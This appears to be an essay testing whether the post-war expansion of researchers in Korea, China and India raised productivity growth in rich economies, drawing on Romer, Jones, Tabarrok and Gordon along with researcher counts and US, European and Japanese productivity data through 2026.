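# Does the growth of global human talent raise growth rates in rich economies? Evidence from the post-war period

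## The question and the argument to be tested

In the long run, growth in the richest countries comes mainly from new ideas, such as better machines, medicines, crop varieties, software and ways of organising work. Since the 1960s, many more people in many more countries have begun producing these ideas. Japan and South Korea built up large research workforces first, China followed, and India has begun to. Yet the economies that were already rich did not grow faster. Beckworth (2019), in *Alex Tabarrok on the Elements of Economic Growth*, described American productivity as growing at one trend rate from the end of the Second World War to the 1970s and at a lower one afterwards, apart from a brief revival around 2000. According to the essay *Productivity Is Everything*, almost all other high-income countries also slowed after 1973.

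If research drives growth, a much larger number of researchers should have produced faster growth. Artificial intelligence has renewed interest in the mismatch between research and growth. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* starts from this mismatch and examines whether millions of AI researchers would speed up growth, given that the United States has already added many human researchers during decades of weak productivity growth. The economist Charles Jones, in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), thinks it quite possible that automating intelligence will push American growth above its 150-year average of 2 percent a year. The spread of research to Asia is probably the closest historical test of that idea, though it added human researchers over decades.

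### Frontier growth and catch-up growth

Frontier economies, above all the United States, have productivity near the highest in the world, so they grow mainly through new ideas. Catch-up growth comes from adopting methods already in use elsewhere. In an interview with Beckworth, the economist Alex Tabarrok used this distinction to explain how China could grow at 10 percent a year with worse institutions than the United States. When Mao died in 1976, people in China lived on perhaps $400 to $500 a year. They could get much richer by saving a lot and building what the West already had. South Korea did the same earlier, growing at 7 percent a year or more, a rate that doubles an economy in ten years. Growth slows as the gap closes, because a country that has caught up has to do its own research.

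The rapid growth of South Korea and China does not settle whether more researchers raise growth, because most of it would have been possible with the world's existing stock of ideas. We should look for the effect of additional ideas in economies at the frontier.

Economists usually measure progress in rich economies by total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Suppose a country's output grows by 3 percent in a year, while hours worked grow by 1 percent and the stock of machines and buildings grows by 3 percent. If labour is weighted at two thirds and capital at one third, roughly their shares of income, combined inputs grow by about 1.7 percent. The remaining 1.3 percent is TFP growth, the part of output growth that the increases in labour and capital do not explain.

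New ideas raise TFP, but so does anything else that helps a country make better use of its resources. TFP in Italy and Spain fell for two decades. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, points out that these countries clearly did not lose ideas over that period, and attributes the decline to labour and capital ending up in the wrong firms and jobs. Tabarrok gives the example of the Soviet Union, which had a highly trained scientific workforce but could not turn its discoveries into goods that consumers wanted. A slowdown in TFP is therefore weaker evidence of a shortage of new ideas than it first appears.

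### Ideas as nonrival goods

A researcher in Seoul can matter to a worker in Ohio because ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use an idea at once without using it up. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) put this property at the centre of growth theory. Most goods are rival, so if a surgeon spends an hour on one patient, no other patient can have that hour.

Romer's example was a computer hard disk. A firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte drive. With a $10 million factory and 100 workers, it then makes 100,000 drives a year, or 2 million megabytes of storage (Romer wrote 2 trillion megabytes, evidently a slip for bytes). To double output, the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but not a second design. Suppose the firm had also doubled the engineering time to 20,000 hours and designed a 30-megabyte drive that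 the same factories could make. Two factories would then make 200,000 of these a year, or 6 million megabytes, so doubling every input would triple output.

One more computer equips one worker, whereas a spreadsheet program, once written, can equip a million. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas rather than on ideas per person. Factories in different countries can use the same idea, so the number of researchers worldwide matters for each country's income. For this reason, Jones warns against relating a country's growth only to its own researchers, since countries such as Luxembourg and Singapore clearly rely on inventions from abroad.

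Nonrivalry makes it technically feasible for any number of people to use an idea at once, but it does not guarantee that they will. Patents can keep an idea from people who would benefit from it, and ideas can be lost, as the recipe for Roman concrete was. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, mentions both cases but treats them as qualifications that leave the basic point standing. They may matter a good deal for growth in rich economies, because an idea must reach an economy before it can raise productivity there.

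### Level effects and growth effects

More researchers could raise income per person in two ways. A level effect leaves income permanently higher but raises its growth rate only temporarily, while a growth effect raises the growth rate permanently. For example, an influx of researchers might raise a country's growth rate from 2 to 2.4 percent a year. With a level effect, growth would return to 2 percent after, say, fifty years. With a growth effect, it would stay at 2.4 percent.

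| Year | No influx (2 percent) | Level effect (2.4 percent for 50 years, then 2 percent) | Growth effect (2.4 percent throughout) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 50 | $135,000 | $164,000 | $164,000 |
| 100 | $362,000 | $441,000 | $536,000 |

With a level effect, income ends up about 22 percent above the path without the influx and stays 22 percent above it. With a growth effect the gap is 48 percent after a century and goes on widening. (A real level effect would fade gradually and would not stop dead in year 50.)

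The two paths are identical for the first fifty years. The period since the 1960s is not much longer than that, so we could hardly distinguish a level effect from a growth effect using income data from it, even if nothing else had changed. But both effects imply extra growth along the way, so both contradict the view that the influx did nothing.

Theorists disagree about which effect to expect. In Romer's 1990 model, a larger stock of skilled people available for research permanently raises the growth rate. In Jones's semi-endogenous growth model, long-run growth depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, not on how many there are, so a one-off increase has only a level effect.

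### Tabarrok's forecast

Tabarrok, who teaches at George Mason University, made the clearest optimistic case in a TED talk in February 2009, a few months into the financial crisis. In *How ideas trump crises* (Tabarrok, 2009), he argued that the growing wealth of China, India and Africa would make everybody richer, including Americans, and gave two reasons.

One was larger markets for ideas. It is better to have a common disease than an equally severe rare one, because more drugs exist to treat the common one. Developing a drug costs about the same whether a thousand people need it or a million, but a million patients bring in far more revenue. If China and India were as rich as the United States, Tabarrok said, the market for cancer drugs would be eight times larger, and firms would have that much more reason to look for them. Romer's model supports this argument. It implies that joining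 a larger world market raises a country's growth rate, though size in the model means the stock of human capital, not population.

His other reason was that more people would be creating ideas. In 2009 scientists and engineers made up less than a tenth of one percent of the world's population. Tabarrok estimated that there would be more than five times as many if the whole world were as wealthy as the United States. He compared humanity to a giant parallel computer with billions of its processors offline. He took China's growing university enrollment as a sign that they were coming online, with new students rising from under one million in 1996 to over five million in 2006. He was glad that the United States was losing its lead in ideas, since it and a handful of other countries had borne the cost of research for too long.

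Tabarrok said that world growth had been a little over 2 percent a year in the twentieth century and could easily be 3.3 percent or more in the twenty-first. At 3.3 percent, average world GDP per person would reach $200,000 by 2100, and American GDP per person would be over $1 million. He called this a rather modest prediction.

The arithmetic is right. Growth of 3.3 percent over the 91 years from 2009 to 2100 multiplies income about nineteen times, so $200,000 implies a world average of a little over $10,000 at the start, which is close to the actual figure. At 2 percent, the same starting income would reach only $63,000. But poor countries could raise the world average a long way towards $200,000 by catching up, without any acceleration at the frontier. The claim about the United States is bolder, because American income would have to grow at about 3.4 percent a year to rise from roughly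 $47,000 per person in 2009 to a million in 2100. Jones (2023), in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, reports a long-run average of 2 percent.

Other economists who share Tabarrok's reasoning expect a much smaller effect. Jones also looks forward to "finding new Einsteins" in China and India, but he estimates that a three- or sevenfold increase in the world's researchers as poorer countries develop would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth over a century. An effect of that size would be much harder to detect than an acceleration on Tabarrok's scale, because growth varies by more than that from one decade to the next.

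Tabarrok puts the case more cautiously in a later teaching video, Marginal Revolution University's *The Idea Equation*. He writes the output of ideas as population times incentives times ideas per hour, and he is confident about the first two. China went from about half a researcher per thousand people in 2000 to one per thousand roughly ten years later, and seven nations that accounted for 92 percent of the world's research spending in 1990 now account for 56 percent. He calls ideas per hour the most mysterious of the three and grants that it may be falling, in which case the world would need more researchers just to produce the same number of ideas.

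### The pessimistic argument

A pessimist can accept nearly everything Tabarrok said about the spread of research and come to the opposite view of what it is worth. Tyler Cowen, Tabarrok's co-author, came near to doing so in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, when he objected to population-based growth models that a larger effective world population had not made many fields more innovative. Set out in full, the argument runs:

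1. The global talent pool, meaning the people in all countries who work at producing new ideas, grew several-fold after the 1960s.
2. Ideas cross borders, so the rich economies draw on the whole pool and not only on their own researchers.
3. Growth in the rich economies did not rise.
4. Without the larger pool, growth in the rich economies would have been no lower than it was.

Therefore, a larger supply of talent adds little to growth at the frontier.

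People who make this argument usually stop at premise 3, but the conclusion depends on premise 4. Suppose frontier growth was 2 percent a year before the newcomers arrived and 1.5 percent afterwards. These figures don't show whether the newcomers raised growth. If growth would have been 1.5 percent without them too, they added nothing. If it would have been 1.1 percent, they added 0.4 points a year, which made incomes about 22 percent higher after fifty years.

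Premise 4 is plausible because the newcomers may have spent their time mastering known technology, or made discoveries that researchers in rich countries would soon have made anyway. There are also good reasons to doubt it. Each new idea may take more research than the last, and other sources of growth, such as rising years of schooling, may have been running out. In that case, the growing number of researchers could have kept the growth rate from falling.

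The four premises need different kinds of evidence. Premise 1 can be tested mostly by counting researchers. The OECD, a group of mainly rich countries, publishes full-time-equivalent research employment for its members and for China and Russia, which can be checked against figures on research spending, university degrees and patents. Weighting the researchers is harder, because the total counts an engineer who adapts a known process for a local factory the same as one who designs a new kind of chip. Jones leaves open how much Chinese research has advanced the frontier and how much has gone into catching up.

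Economists can look for evidence on premise 2, that ideas cross borders, in inventions patented in several countries, citations of foreign patents, and imported goods that contain foreign designs. They can also follow scientists who emigrate, and compare industries that are more and less exposed to research abroad. If ideas did not cross borders, the results of Korean or Chinese talent would never have reached American firms, so slow growth in the United States would be no evidence against the value of that talent. But Tabarrok's forecast would also lose its support, because it depends on premise 2 as much as the pessimist's argument does.

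The evidence for premise 3 comes from national accounts, in particular long series of GDP per person and TFP. Whether the premise holds can depend on the starting year, since growth was unusually high in the 1950s and 1960s, and on whether the statistics miss the value of free goods such as internet search. Jones addresses the second concern by looking separately at manufacturing, which economists traditionally regard as the best-measured part of the economy.

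The evidence on premise 4 has to be indirect, because we can't observe the growth that would have happened in a different world. Growth accounting divides past growth among its sources, such as schooling, research effort and better use of talent, and then estimates how much would remain without one of them. A second method is to build a model of how researchers produce ideas, fit it to the data, and run it again with fewer researchers. A third compares later outcomes in places or industries that received different amounts of foreign talent or ideas for reasons unrelated to their prospects. The third method relies least on theory, but it measures differences between places, so it misses the effect of ideas that benefit every place equally. The first two can capture worldwide effects, but their results depend heavily on how quickly the researcher assumes new ideas are getting harder to find.

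## How fast the world's pool of researchers grew

The number of researchers has risen several-fold since the 1960s, so premise 1 of the pessimistic argument holds. For most of that time, though, the increase came mainly from already rich countries putting a growing share of their workers into research. Korea began contributing early but is small, China became a major contributor only after 2000, and India still has few researchers at home.

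### Who counts as a researcher

Statisticians count researchers in full-time equivalents (FTE). UNESCO's definition, which appears in Our World in Data's *Researchers in R&D per million people* (2025), divides the hours spent on R&D in a given period by the hours conventionally worked. A professor who spends 60 percent of the year teaching and the rest on research counts as 0.4 of a researcher. In Japan, this adjustment reduces the 2023 count from about 910,000 researchers to 706,000, according to the country's science ministry, MEXT (2024).

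The OECD (2026) definition of researchers includes scientists as well as managers and engineers who design and oversee R&D projects, in both firms and universities. It excludes technicians and support staff, who are counted only in the broader category of R&D personnel.

Many people who produce ideas are in neither category. An engineer who keeps a production line running and occasionally improves it is usually not doing R&D by the statistical definition. Science, engineering and computing professionals hold about 7 percent of jobs across OECD and EU economies, whereas R&D personnel make up about 1.6 percent of employment in the OECD. Jones adds the founders of new firms, whose work is arguably research but is rarely counted. Our World in Data (2026) explains that survey offices work from registers of known R&D performers and have to search for new or occasional ones, so they can easily miss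 small firms.

An undercount distorts the growth rate only if the missing part grew at a different pace from the rest. If half of all research had always gone unrecorded, the recorded half would still grow at the true rate. But if formal laboratories gradually replaced unrecorded tinkering on the shop floor, the recorded number would rise faster than the true one. Jones acknowledges that research intensity, correctly measured, may not be rising at all. The risk of distortion is greatest for the early decades, because the OECD series that Jones uses starts in 1981 and the World Bank's version of the UNESCO series starts in 1996.

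### The count since 1950

For a longer view we have to rely on a narrower group of countries. Fernald and Jones (2014), in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, estimate that research employment in the advanced economies grew 4.2 percent a year from 1950 to 2007. That is roughly a tenfold increase over the whole period, and more than fivefold from 1965.

Astronomy offers a partial check that does not depend on R&D surveys. *Demographics and growth of the astronomy and astrophysics community* (2026) counts the people who publish in the field and finds that their number grew by 4.3 percent a year between 1975 and 2025, or about eightfold overall. This is only one field, and longer author lists may have inflated the count, but the growth rate is close to the survey-based one.

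From 1981 Jones has comparable data for more countries. He split the period at 2003:

| Research employment, growth per year | Up to 2003 | 2003–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.4% (from 1981) | 2.1% |
| OECD countries | 4.1% (from 1981) | 2.8% |
| OECD plus China and Russia | 3.2% (from 1991) | 3.0% |

At these rates, American research employment nearly tripled between 1981 and 2018, and the OECD's rose more than three and a half times. The pool is still small. *How many people in the world do research and development?* quotes a UNESCO figure of 7.8 million full-time-equivalent researchers for 2013, and Jones puts the world total below 10 million, or one or two people in every thousand.

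The slowdown in the first two rows does not continue in more recent figures. Researchers rose from 0.8 to 1.1 percent of employment in the average OECD country between 2015 and 2024. Even with no growth in total employment, that implies the number of researchers grew about 3.5 percent a year, though rounding could shift this estimate by about a percentage point either way, and the average gives small countries a lot of weight. Real R&D spending has grown more slowly. The OECD (2026) reported in its March indicators that spending grew 2.6 percent in 2024 for its members as a group, 3.4 percent in the United States and only 0.4 percent in the European Union.

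### Korea, China and India

The next table compares the newcomers with the older research economies. The researcher counts come from MEXT, which compiled them mostly from OECD data. The R&D shares come from NCSES's *Discovery*, part of the US government's science and engineering indicators for 2026.

| | Researchers (FTE) | Per 10,000 people | R&D as share of GDP, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2,406,000 (2021) | 17.0 | 2.69% |
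| EU-27 | 1,976,000 (2021) | 44.1 | 2.13% |
| United States | 1,493,000 (2020) | 45.0 | 3.44% |
| Japan | 705,000 (2022) | 56.4 | 3.62% |
| South Korea | 471,000 (2021) | 91.0 | 5.13% |
| Russia | 397,000 (2020) | 27.1 | – |
| India | 342,000 (2018) | 2.5 | – |
| United Kingdom | 296,000 (2017) | 44.8 | 2.75% (2023) |

Korea does more research for its size than any other country in the table. It has twice as many researchers per head as the United States and spends a share of GDP on R&D that is about 50 percent larger. Fernald and Jones point out that Korea reached this level by raising research spending even faster than its GDP for decades. But Korea has only about 52 million people, and its researchers make up roughly 6 percent of the 8.1 million in the table. Even if Korea had started from nothing in 1981, it would have added only about 0.15 percentage points a year to the total's growth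 over the next forty years. Korea is an OECD member, so Jones's OECD row already includes it.

Japan entered earlier still, and its intake of new doctoral students fell from 18,232 in 2003 to 15,014 in 2023, according to MEXT. A country adds a lot to the growth of the pool while it is building up its research workforce and much less afterwards.

China's entry was the most important, and we can date it fairly well. Fernald and Jones cite the labour economist Richard Freeman, who noted that China produced almost no science and engineering PhDs in 1978 and forecast in 2009 that it would produce 25 percent more than the United States by 2010. The latest figures, in NCSES's *Executive Summary*, are 53,000 in China in 2022 and 45,000 in the United States in 2023, a lead of about 18 percent. People on temporary visas earned 38 percent of American science and engineering doctorates in 2024.

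Data on R&D spending suggest a similar date. According to Agarwal's *U.S. Strengths in Science Persist, But China's Momentum Is Growing* (2026), China did about 5 percent of the world's R&D in 2000 and the United States did 39 percent. By 2024 the two were nearly level, at 30 and 29 percent, after adjusting for differences in prices. *China Overtakes the United States in R&D Investment* (2026), from the advocacy institute ITIF, reports that Chinese R&D has grown by more than 12 percent a year in real terms since 2004.

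The number of researchers in China rose less steeply, from 1,080 per million people in 2013 to 2,107 in 2023, or about 7 percent a year, according to World Bank data quoted in *Who Can Change Course?* (2026). With some 1.4 billion people, China had about 3 million researchers in 2023. Its R&D spending rose from 1.96 to 2.58 percent of GDP over the same period, according to the same data.

India still has few researchers for its size, with 2.5 per 10,000 residents in 2018, about an eighteenth of the American rate. Science, engineering and computing professionals of all kinds, most of whom do no research, make up less than 2 percent of its workforce. Indian authors produce 7 percent of the world's science and engineering articles, more than those of any country except China and the United States, and many Indian scientists work abroad, where the receiving country counts them. But in 2014 Fernald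 and Jones judged that China and India together had probably contributed a negligible amount to technological progress over the previous fifty years. That may still be nearly true of researchers working in India. If India ever did research at the American rate, it would have more than 6 million researchers, nearly as many as the table's current total.

### Why China did not speed up the count

China, a country of 1.4 billion people, built the world's largest research workforce over twenty years, but surprisingly the world total did not grow faster. When Jones includes China and Russia, growth in the number of researchers falls slightly, from 3.2 percent before 2003 to 3.0 percent after. He correctly concludes that adding China makes up for most of the slowdown seen in the OECD, though the comparison needs some care.

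A group's growth rate is the average of its members' growth rates, weighted by size. From 2003 to 2018, research employment grew 2.8 percent a year in the OECD and 3.0 percent when China and Russia are included. Since those two countries made up perhaps a quarter to a third of the larger group, their combined research employment must have grown by about 3.5 percent a year. China's own count has risen twice as fast as that since 2013.

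A change of definition is one likely reason for the low figure. MEXT notes that Chinese data up to 2008 did not follow the Frascati Manual, the OECD's rulebook for R&D surveys. If the older data counted researchers more loosely, the switch would have cut the recorded number, and any growth rate that spans it would be too low.

Most of the difference between the second and third rows of Jones's table comes from before 2003, when the larger group grew at 3.2 percent and the OECD at 4.1. Falling Russian research employment in the 1990s held the larger group back. Jones had no Russian data before 1994 and assumed that the 1991–1993 values equalled the 1994 one, so the larger group's true growth rate was probably a little lower. The larger group's series also starts ten years later than the OECD's. The third row therefore looks steady partly because its growth started low, and China's rise is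 only part of the explanation.

If much Chinese research went into catching up, a Chinese researcher in 2000 should count as less than one full researcher. The assumption most favourable to an acceleration is that Chinese researchers added nothing to the frontier in 2000 and counted in full by 2021. The other countries in the table had about 5.7 million researchers. If their number had been growing at the OECD's 2.8 percent a year, they would have had 3.2 million in 2000. The effective pool would then have grown from 3.2 million to 8.1 million in 21 years, or about 4.5 percent a year. That is only slightly faster than the 4.1 percent a year at which the OECD's own research employment grew between 1981 and 2003.

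China's growth made a large difference to the total. If the number of Chinese researchers had stayed at its 2000 level (about 0.6 million, using Tabarrok's figure of half a researcher per thousand people), the table would add up to 6.3 million instead of 8.1 million, and the pool would have grown more than a percentage point a year more slowly. The newcomers became the main source of growth just as the older research economies were slowing down.

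This may now be changing. China has about 30 percent of the researchers in the table, and its 7 percent annual growth adds about 2 percentage points to the growth of the total. If the rest still grow at 2.8 percent, they add another 2. That puts the current growth rate at about 4 percent a year, roughly the OECD's pace before 2003. Tabarrok's forecast of faster growth in rich countries would be easier to believe if the pool were clearly growing faster than it used to, but it is not yet.

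### Heads and talent

The figures so far are counts of people, and a million researchers in 2020 may not contribute as much as a million did in 1960. The counts are also not quite comparable across countries. Korean figures up to 2006 left out the humanities and social sciences. China is the only economy in the OECD's database where researchers are less than half of R&D personnel, at 42 percent against an average of 68, with technicians and support staff making up the rest. Counting all R&D personnel would give China a considerably bigger share of the pool.

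The number of papers published is a poor measure of the number of researchers. Tijssen, van Wijk and Yegros (2026), in *Growth of global science*, compared university researchers in 47 countries with the number of articles those countries published. Between 2000 and 2021 the number of researchers doubled and the number of articles tripled, so the average researcher's output rose from 2.0 papers a year to 3.3. Researchers probably weren't each having 65 percent more ideas. To explain the rise, Tijssen and colleagues mention better working methods, more collaboration, stronger incentives to publish and more places to do so. The problem is worse for China. Its output more than doubled between 2018 and 2025, according to *The Securitization of Science* (2026), while its papers without foreign co-authors drew fewer citations than the world average until about 2024.

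The best evidence that the average researcher has become less able comes from the United States. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) note that the share of American workers in research tripled after 1960. If the most able people were already in research, the newcomers must have been less able. They estimate that the average ability of researchers fell by about 49 percent between 1960 and 2017.

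Nobody measured researchers' ability in 1960, so Ekerdt and Wu inferred it from pay. They identified scientists and engineers who did R&D using a survey that asks college graduates what they do at work, and combined it with census data to go back to 1960. They then modelled how people decide whether to go to college and, if they go, whether to do research. Two patterns in the data determine the result. Researchers' earnings became much more spread out, as we would expect if the profession had taken in less able people alongside the strong ones. Researchers who left for other graduate jobs had also been earning less than those who stayed, which suggests that people on the edge of the profession are less able than its average member.

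In the model, almost all of the decline came from the expansion of college education. The share of graduates who do research fell, which by itself raised the average slightly.

If the research share tripled while researchers' average ability fell by 49 percent, the effective amount of research per American worker rose by only about half. Spread evenly over the 57 years, the fall in ability takes about 1.2 percentage points off annual growth, which reduces the 3.4 percent annual rise in American research employment in 1981–2003 to roughly 2.2 percent. The 49 percent figure is somewhat uncertain because it rests on an assumed shape for the distribution of ability. The survey that follows the same people over time also doesn't go back before the 1990s, so the estimate for earlier decades is an extrapolation.

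Other evidence points the same way, though less precisely. In the appendix to a later version of the paper, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) grouped American patent holders by the decade of their first patent and compared citations to their early patents. After adjusting for the year of the patent, inventors who started in the 2010s received about 43 percent fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s. They concede that this could reflect experience, for example if new inventors now have more to learn before they become productive. They also compared two generations of Americans who took the same armed forces aptitude test. Scientists and engineers in the younger generation tended to score lower than those in the older one, while other workers' scores did not fall. Research by Akcigit, Pearce and Prato, cited in the 2024 version, found that the average IQ of new PhD students in Denmark fell substantially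 when the country expanded PhD places in 2002.

Applying the 49 percent to the whole world would be a mistake, because Ekerdt and Wu studied a single country that recruited ever more deeply from its own population. China and India drew researchers from populations that had previously hardly been able to do research, and they still recruit far fewer per head than the United States. A country that opens its universities to able people who could not attend before may raise the average ability of the world's researchers. Among the newcomers, dilution of ability is most likely in Korea, which has twice as many researchers per head as the United States.

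## How growth in rich economies changed after the 1960s

Growth in the rich economies did not rise, so premise 3 of the pessimistic argument is correct. American productivity grew fastest in the quarter-century after the Second World War. Its growth slowed sharply around 1973, recovered for about a decade from the mid-1990s, and then slowed again. It has picked up a little since 2019, but not to the rates of the early 2000s. The size of the slowdown depends a lot on the measure, and total GDP growth, the one newspapers quote most, is the worst guide to the supply of new ideas.

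### The American record

*The Facts of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2015) gives the American figures up to 2007. The last two rows come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026).

| Average growth per year | GDP per person | Output per hour | TFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–73 | 2.50% | 3.3% | about 2.1% |
| 1973–95 | 1.82% | 1.6% | about 0.5% |
| 1995–2007 | 2.13% | 2.8% | about 1.5% |
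| 2007–19 | – | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 2019–25 | – | 2.2% | 1.0% |

GDP per person covers the whole economy, while output per hour and TFP cover only private business, and their first period starts in 1948. Jones's TFP figures also include the effect of the extra investment that better technology brings about. This makes them about one and a half times the usual ones, so the table shows them reduced by a third to match the later official figures.

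After 1973, growth in GDP per person fell by only 0.7 percentage points, but growth in output per hour halved and growth in total factor productivity (TFP) fell by about three quarters. The whole slowdown in output per hour came from TFP. Changes in the make-up of the workforce, such as more schooling, contributed 0.3 points a year both before 1973 and from 1973 to 1990, and capital contributed more than before.

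GDP per person held up better because hours worked per person stopped falling. Gordon (2018), in *Why Has Economic Growth Slowed When Innovation Appears to be Accelerating?*, calculates that hours worked per person aged 16 and over fell by 0.36 percent a year between 1920 and 1970. They then stayed level until 2006, mainly because more women took paid jobs. More hours of work raise income without any new ideas. A researcher in Japan may help an American produce more in an hour but has little influence on how many Americans work, so output per hour and TFP are better tests of premise 3 than GDP per person.

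The choice of starting year matters too, because growth was unusually fast from 1950 to 1973. Jones finds that GDP per person grew 1.76 percent a year from 1870 to 1929 and 1.93 percent from 1973 to 2007. The difference is small, and Fernald and Jones warn that the post-1929 figures are higher partly because statisticians adopted better price indexes and began to count some intellectual investment as output. Growth may have returned to normal after 1973, but it's hard to find a rise as large as Tabarrok forecast.

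### Total GDP and GDP per person

Total GDP has slowed much more dramatically. By Gordon's figures, American GDP grew 3.71 percent a year from 1920 to 1970, 3.17 percent from 1970 to 2006 and 1.35 percent from 2006 to 2016. He compares years with similar unemployment rates, so booms and recessions should not distort the result much. GDP growth is the sum of growth in hours worked and growth in output per hour, and the two behaved differently:

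| Average growth per year | 1920–70 | 1970–2006 | 2006–16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total GDP | 3.71% | 3.17% | 1.35% |
| Output per hour | 2.82% | 1.75% | 0.97% |
| Hours worked | 0.89% | 1.42% | 0.38% |

After 1970, growth in output per hour slowed by more than a percentage point, but the baby-boom generation and many more women entered the workforce, which offset about half of the effect on GDP growth. After 2006, growth in output per hour and growth in hours worked both slowed, and hours accounted for 1.04 points of the 1.82-point fall in GDP growth. Growth in hours slowed because the adult population grew more slowly and a smaller share of it worked. The share of adults working or looking for work fell from 66.0 percent in 2007 to 62.8 percent in 2015–17, and Gordon cites an estimate that ageing explains 2.5 points of that decline.

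CBO (2026), the budget office of the US Congress, expects potential GDP (what the economy can produce without overheating) to grow 2.1 percent a year from 2026 to 2030 and 1.8 percent from 2031 to 2036. It also expects labour force participation to keep falling. Part of the gap between 1.8 percent and the 3.7 percent of 1920–70 comes from the retirement of the baby boomers, so the gap does not show that innovation has halved.

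GDP per person, which removes the effect of population growth, has grown steadily over the long run. Jones puts it at about $3,000 in 1870 and more than $50,000 in 2014, with growth staying close to a trend of 2 percent a year. Even the Great Depression, which cut GDP per person by nearly 20 percent in four years, had no permanent effect on it.

Growth has been stable over 150 years, but that doesn't rule out a serious slowdown since the mid-2000s. If growth runs at 1 percent instead of 2 for a decade, income ends up about 10 percent below trend, which is barely visible on a chart where income rises seventeenfold. By Gordon's measure, output per adult grew only 0.35 percent a year between 2006 and 2016, down from 1.75 percent over the previous 36 years.

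### The figures for 2025 and 2026

TFP in American business outside farming grew 0.8 percent in 2025, down from 1.5 percent in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Output per hour grew faster, by 3.2 percent in 2024 and 2.3 percent in 2025, after the bureau revised both figures up in November 2026 (Parkiet, *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*). The bureau's first estimate for the third quarter of 2026 shows output per hour growing at an annual rate of 3.6 percent, which left it 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier (The Tribune, *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026*, 2026).

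Financial Express' *US economy grows 2.2% in Q2, up sharply from earlier 1.5% estimate* reports that total US GDP grew at annual rates of 2.5 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and 2.2 percent in the second. Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026) reports third-quarter growth of 4.3 percent, revised from 3.4 percent. That revision came about three weeks after the productivity estimate, so the bureau will probably raise that estimate too.

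Whether this amounts to a pickup is disputed. Fleming (2026) argues in *Q1 2026* that it does. He estimates that trend growth in output per hour had reached 2.5 percent by early 2026, up from less than 2 percent between 2009 and 2019, and that it could rival the strong years from 1997 to 2005 if it lasts. His estimate comes from a statistical filter that separates the trend from short-term swings. Such filters are least reliable at the end of a series, because a few strong quarters can pull up the estimated trend. Growth over the previous year was 2.9 percent when Fleming wrote and 2.1 percent two quarters later.

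Fleming also cautions that official data on hours may leave out unauthorised immigrants who are still working. If so, measured productivity is too high, because it includes their output but not their hours.

TFP gives less support for a pickup. The St. Louis Fed's FRED page *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) lists annual growth of 3.9 percent in 2021, −1.1 percent in 2022, 1.6 percent in 2023, 1.5 percent in 2024 and 0.8 percent in 2025. Growth averaged 0.7 percent over 2022–25, barely higher than in the 2010s, but 1.3 percent over 2023–25, the same as in 2000–07. TFP growth is so volatile that three or four years of data are too few to show whether it has picked up.

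Abdelrahman and Foerster (2026), in *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?*, looked for a lasting change in productivity growth using two well-known measures and found no strong evidence of one yet. They are still cautiously optimistic, because the signals were similarly mixed in the early 1990s, just before productivity growth surged.

Productivity growth seems to have improved modestly since the 2010s. Even taken at face value, though, the averages for 2019–25 are below those for 2000–07, when output per hour grew 2.7 percent a year and TFP 1.3 percent. AI is the obvious possible cause of the improvement, but less than 6 percent of large companies outside the technology sector had built it deeply into their operations by 2025, according to a survey that Fleming cites.

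### Western Europe and Japan

The slowdown in Western Europe and Japan was larger and had a separate cause, the end of catch-up growth. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that GDP per person grew about 4 percent a year in Western Europe and about 8 percent in Japan between 1950 and 1973. From 1973 to the late 1990s, it grew a little under 2 percent a year in Western Europe and a little over 2 percent in Japan.

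Subtracting American growth gives a rough estimate of how much of the slowdown outside the United States came from the end of catch-up. Western Europe grew about 1.5 percentage points faster than the United States before 1973 and about as fast afterwards, so the end of catch-up accounts for about 1.5 points of its 2.2-point slowdown, or two thirds. The same calculation gives nearly nine tenths for Japan. The rest is about 0.7 points in each case, the same as the slowdown in American GDP per person. This estimate is crude because it assumes that American growth measures growth at the frontier, but it shows why the very large slowdowns outside the United States are weak evidence about the supply of new ideas.

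Catch-up can't explain Japan's later decline relative to the United States. Fernald and Jones report that Japanese GDP per person peaked at 86 percent of the American level in 1995 and had since fallen to 75 percent, so it grew about 0.8 percentage points a year more slowly than American GDP per person for about seventeen years. They admit that their theory doesn't easily explain this, because it predicts that a country eventually recovers from a financial crisis, as the United States did after the 1930s. Ageing explains part of the decline, since a country with more pensioners produces less per person even if each worker is as productive as before. Japan also has more researchers per head than the United States, so a country can evidently do a great deal of research and still fall behind. We'd expect this if research results are available to everyone and the country's problems have other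 causes.

### Explanations of the slowdown

Economists have debated the 1973 slowdown for half a century, and Jones thinks nobody has convincingly identified its causes. Six explanations come up most often.

Robert Gordon offers the best-known explanation for the slowdown. He argues that the great inventions of the late nineteenth century, such as electricity and the internal combustion engine, could transform the economy only once, and that their effects had largely run out by about 1970. Computers and the internet then gave productivity a second, smaller boost, which faded once offices and shops had reorganised around them. Gordon thinks there are still useful things to invent, but he argues that each new idea must have been adding less to output after 2006, because patents kept rising while productivity growth fell.

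The pattern of growth fits this story well, with fast growth from 1920 to 1970 and from 1996 to 2006 and slow growth otherwise. This is unsurprising, because we mostly judge how much an invention mattered by the productivity growth that followed. But Jones notes that steam, electricity and semiconductors never pushed American growth above its 2 percent trend for long, and suggests that a major new technology every few decades may be what kept the trend going. If so, a slow period may only mean that the next technology has yet to spread. Gordon expected little from AI in 2018, when he wrote that robots and AI were replacing workers slowly and in a minority of industries, but AI has changed a great deal since then.

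A related explanation is that research itself has become less productive, so that a given number of researchers produces less growth.

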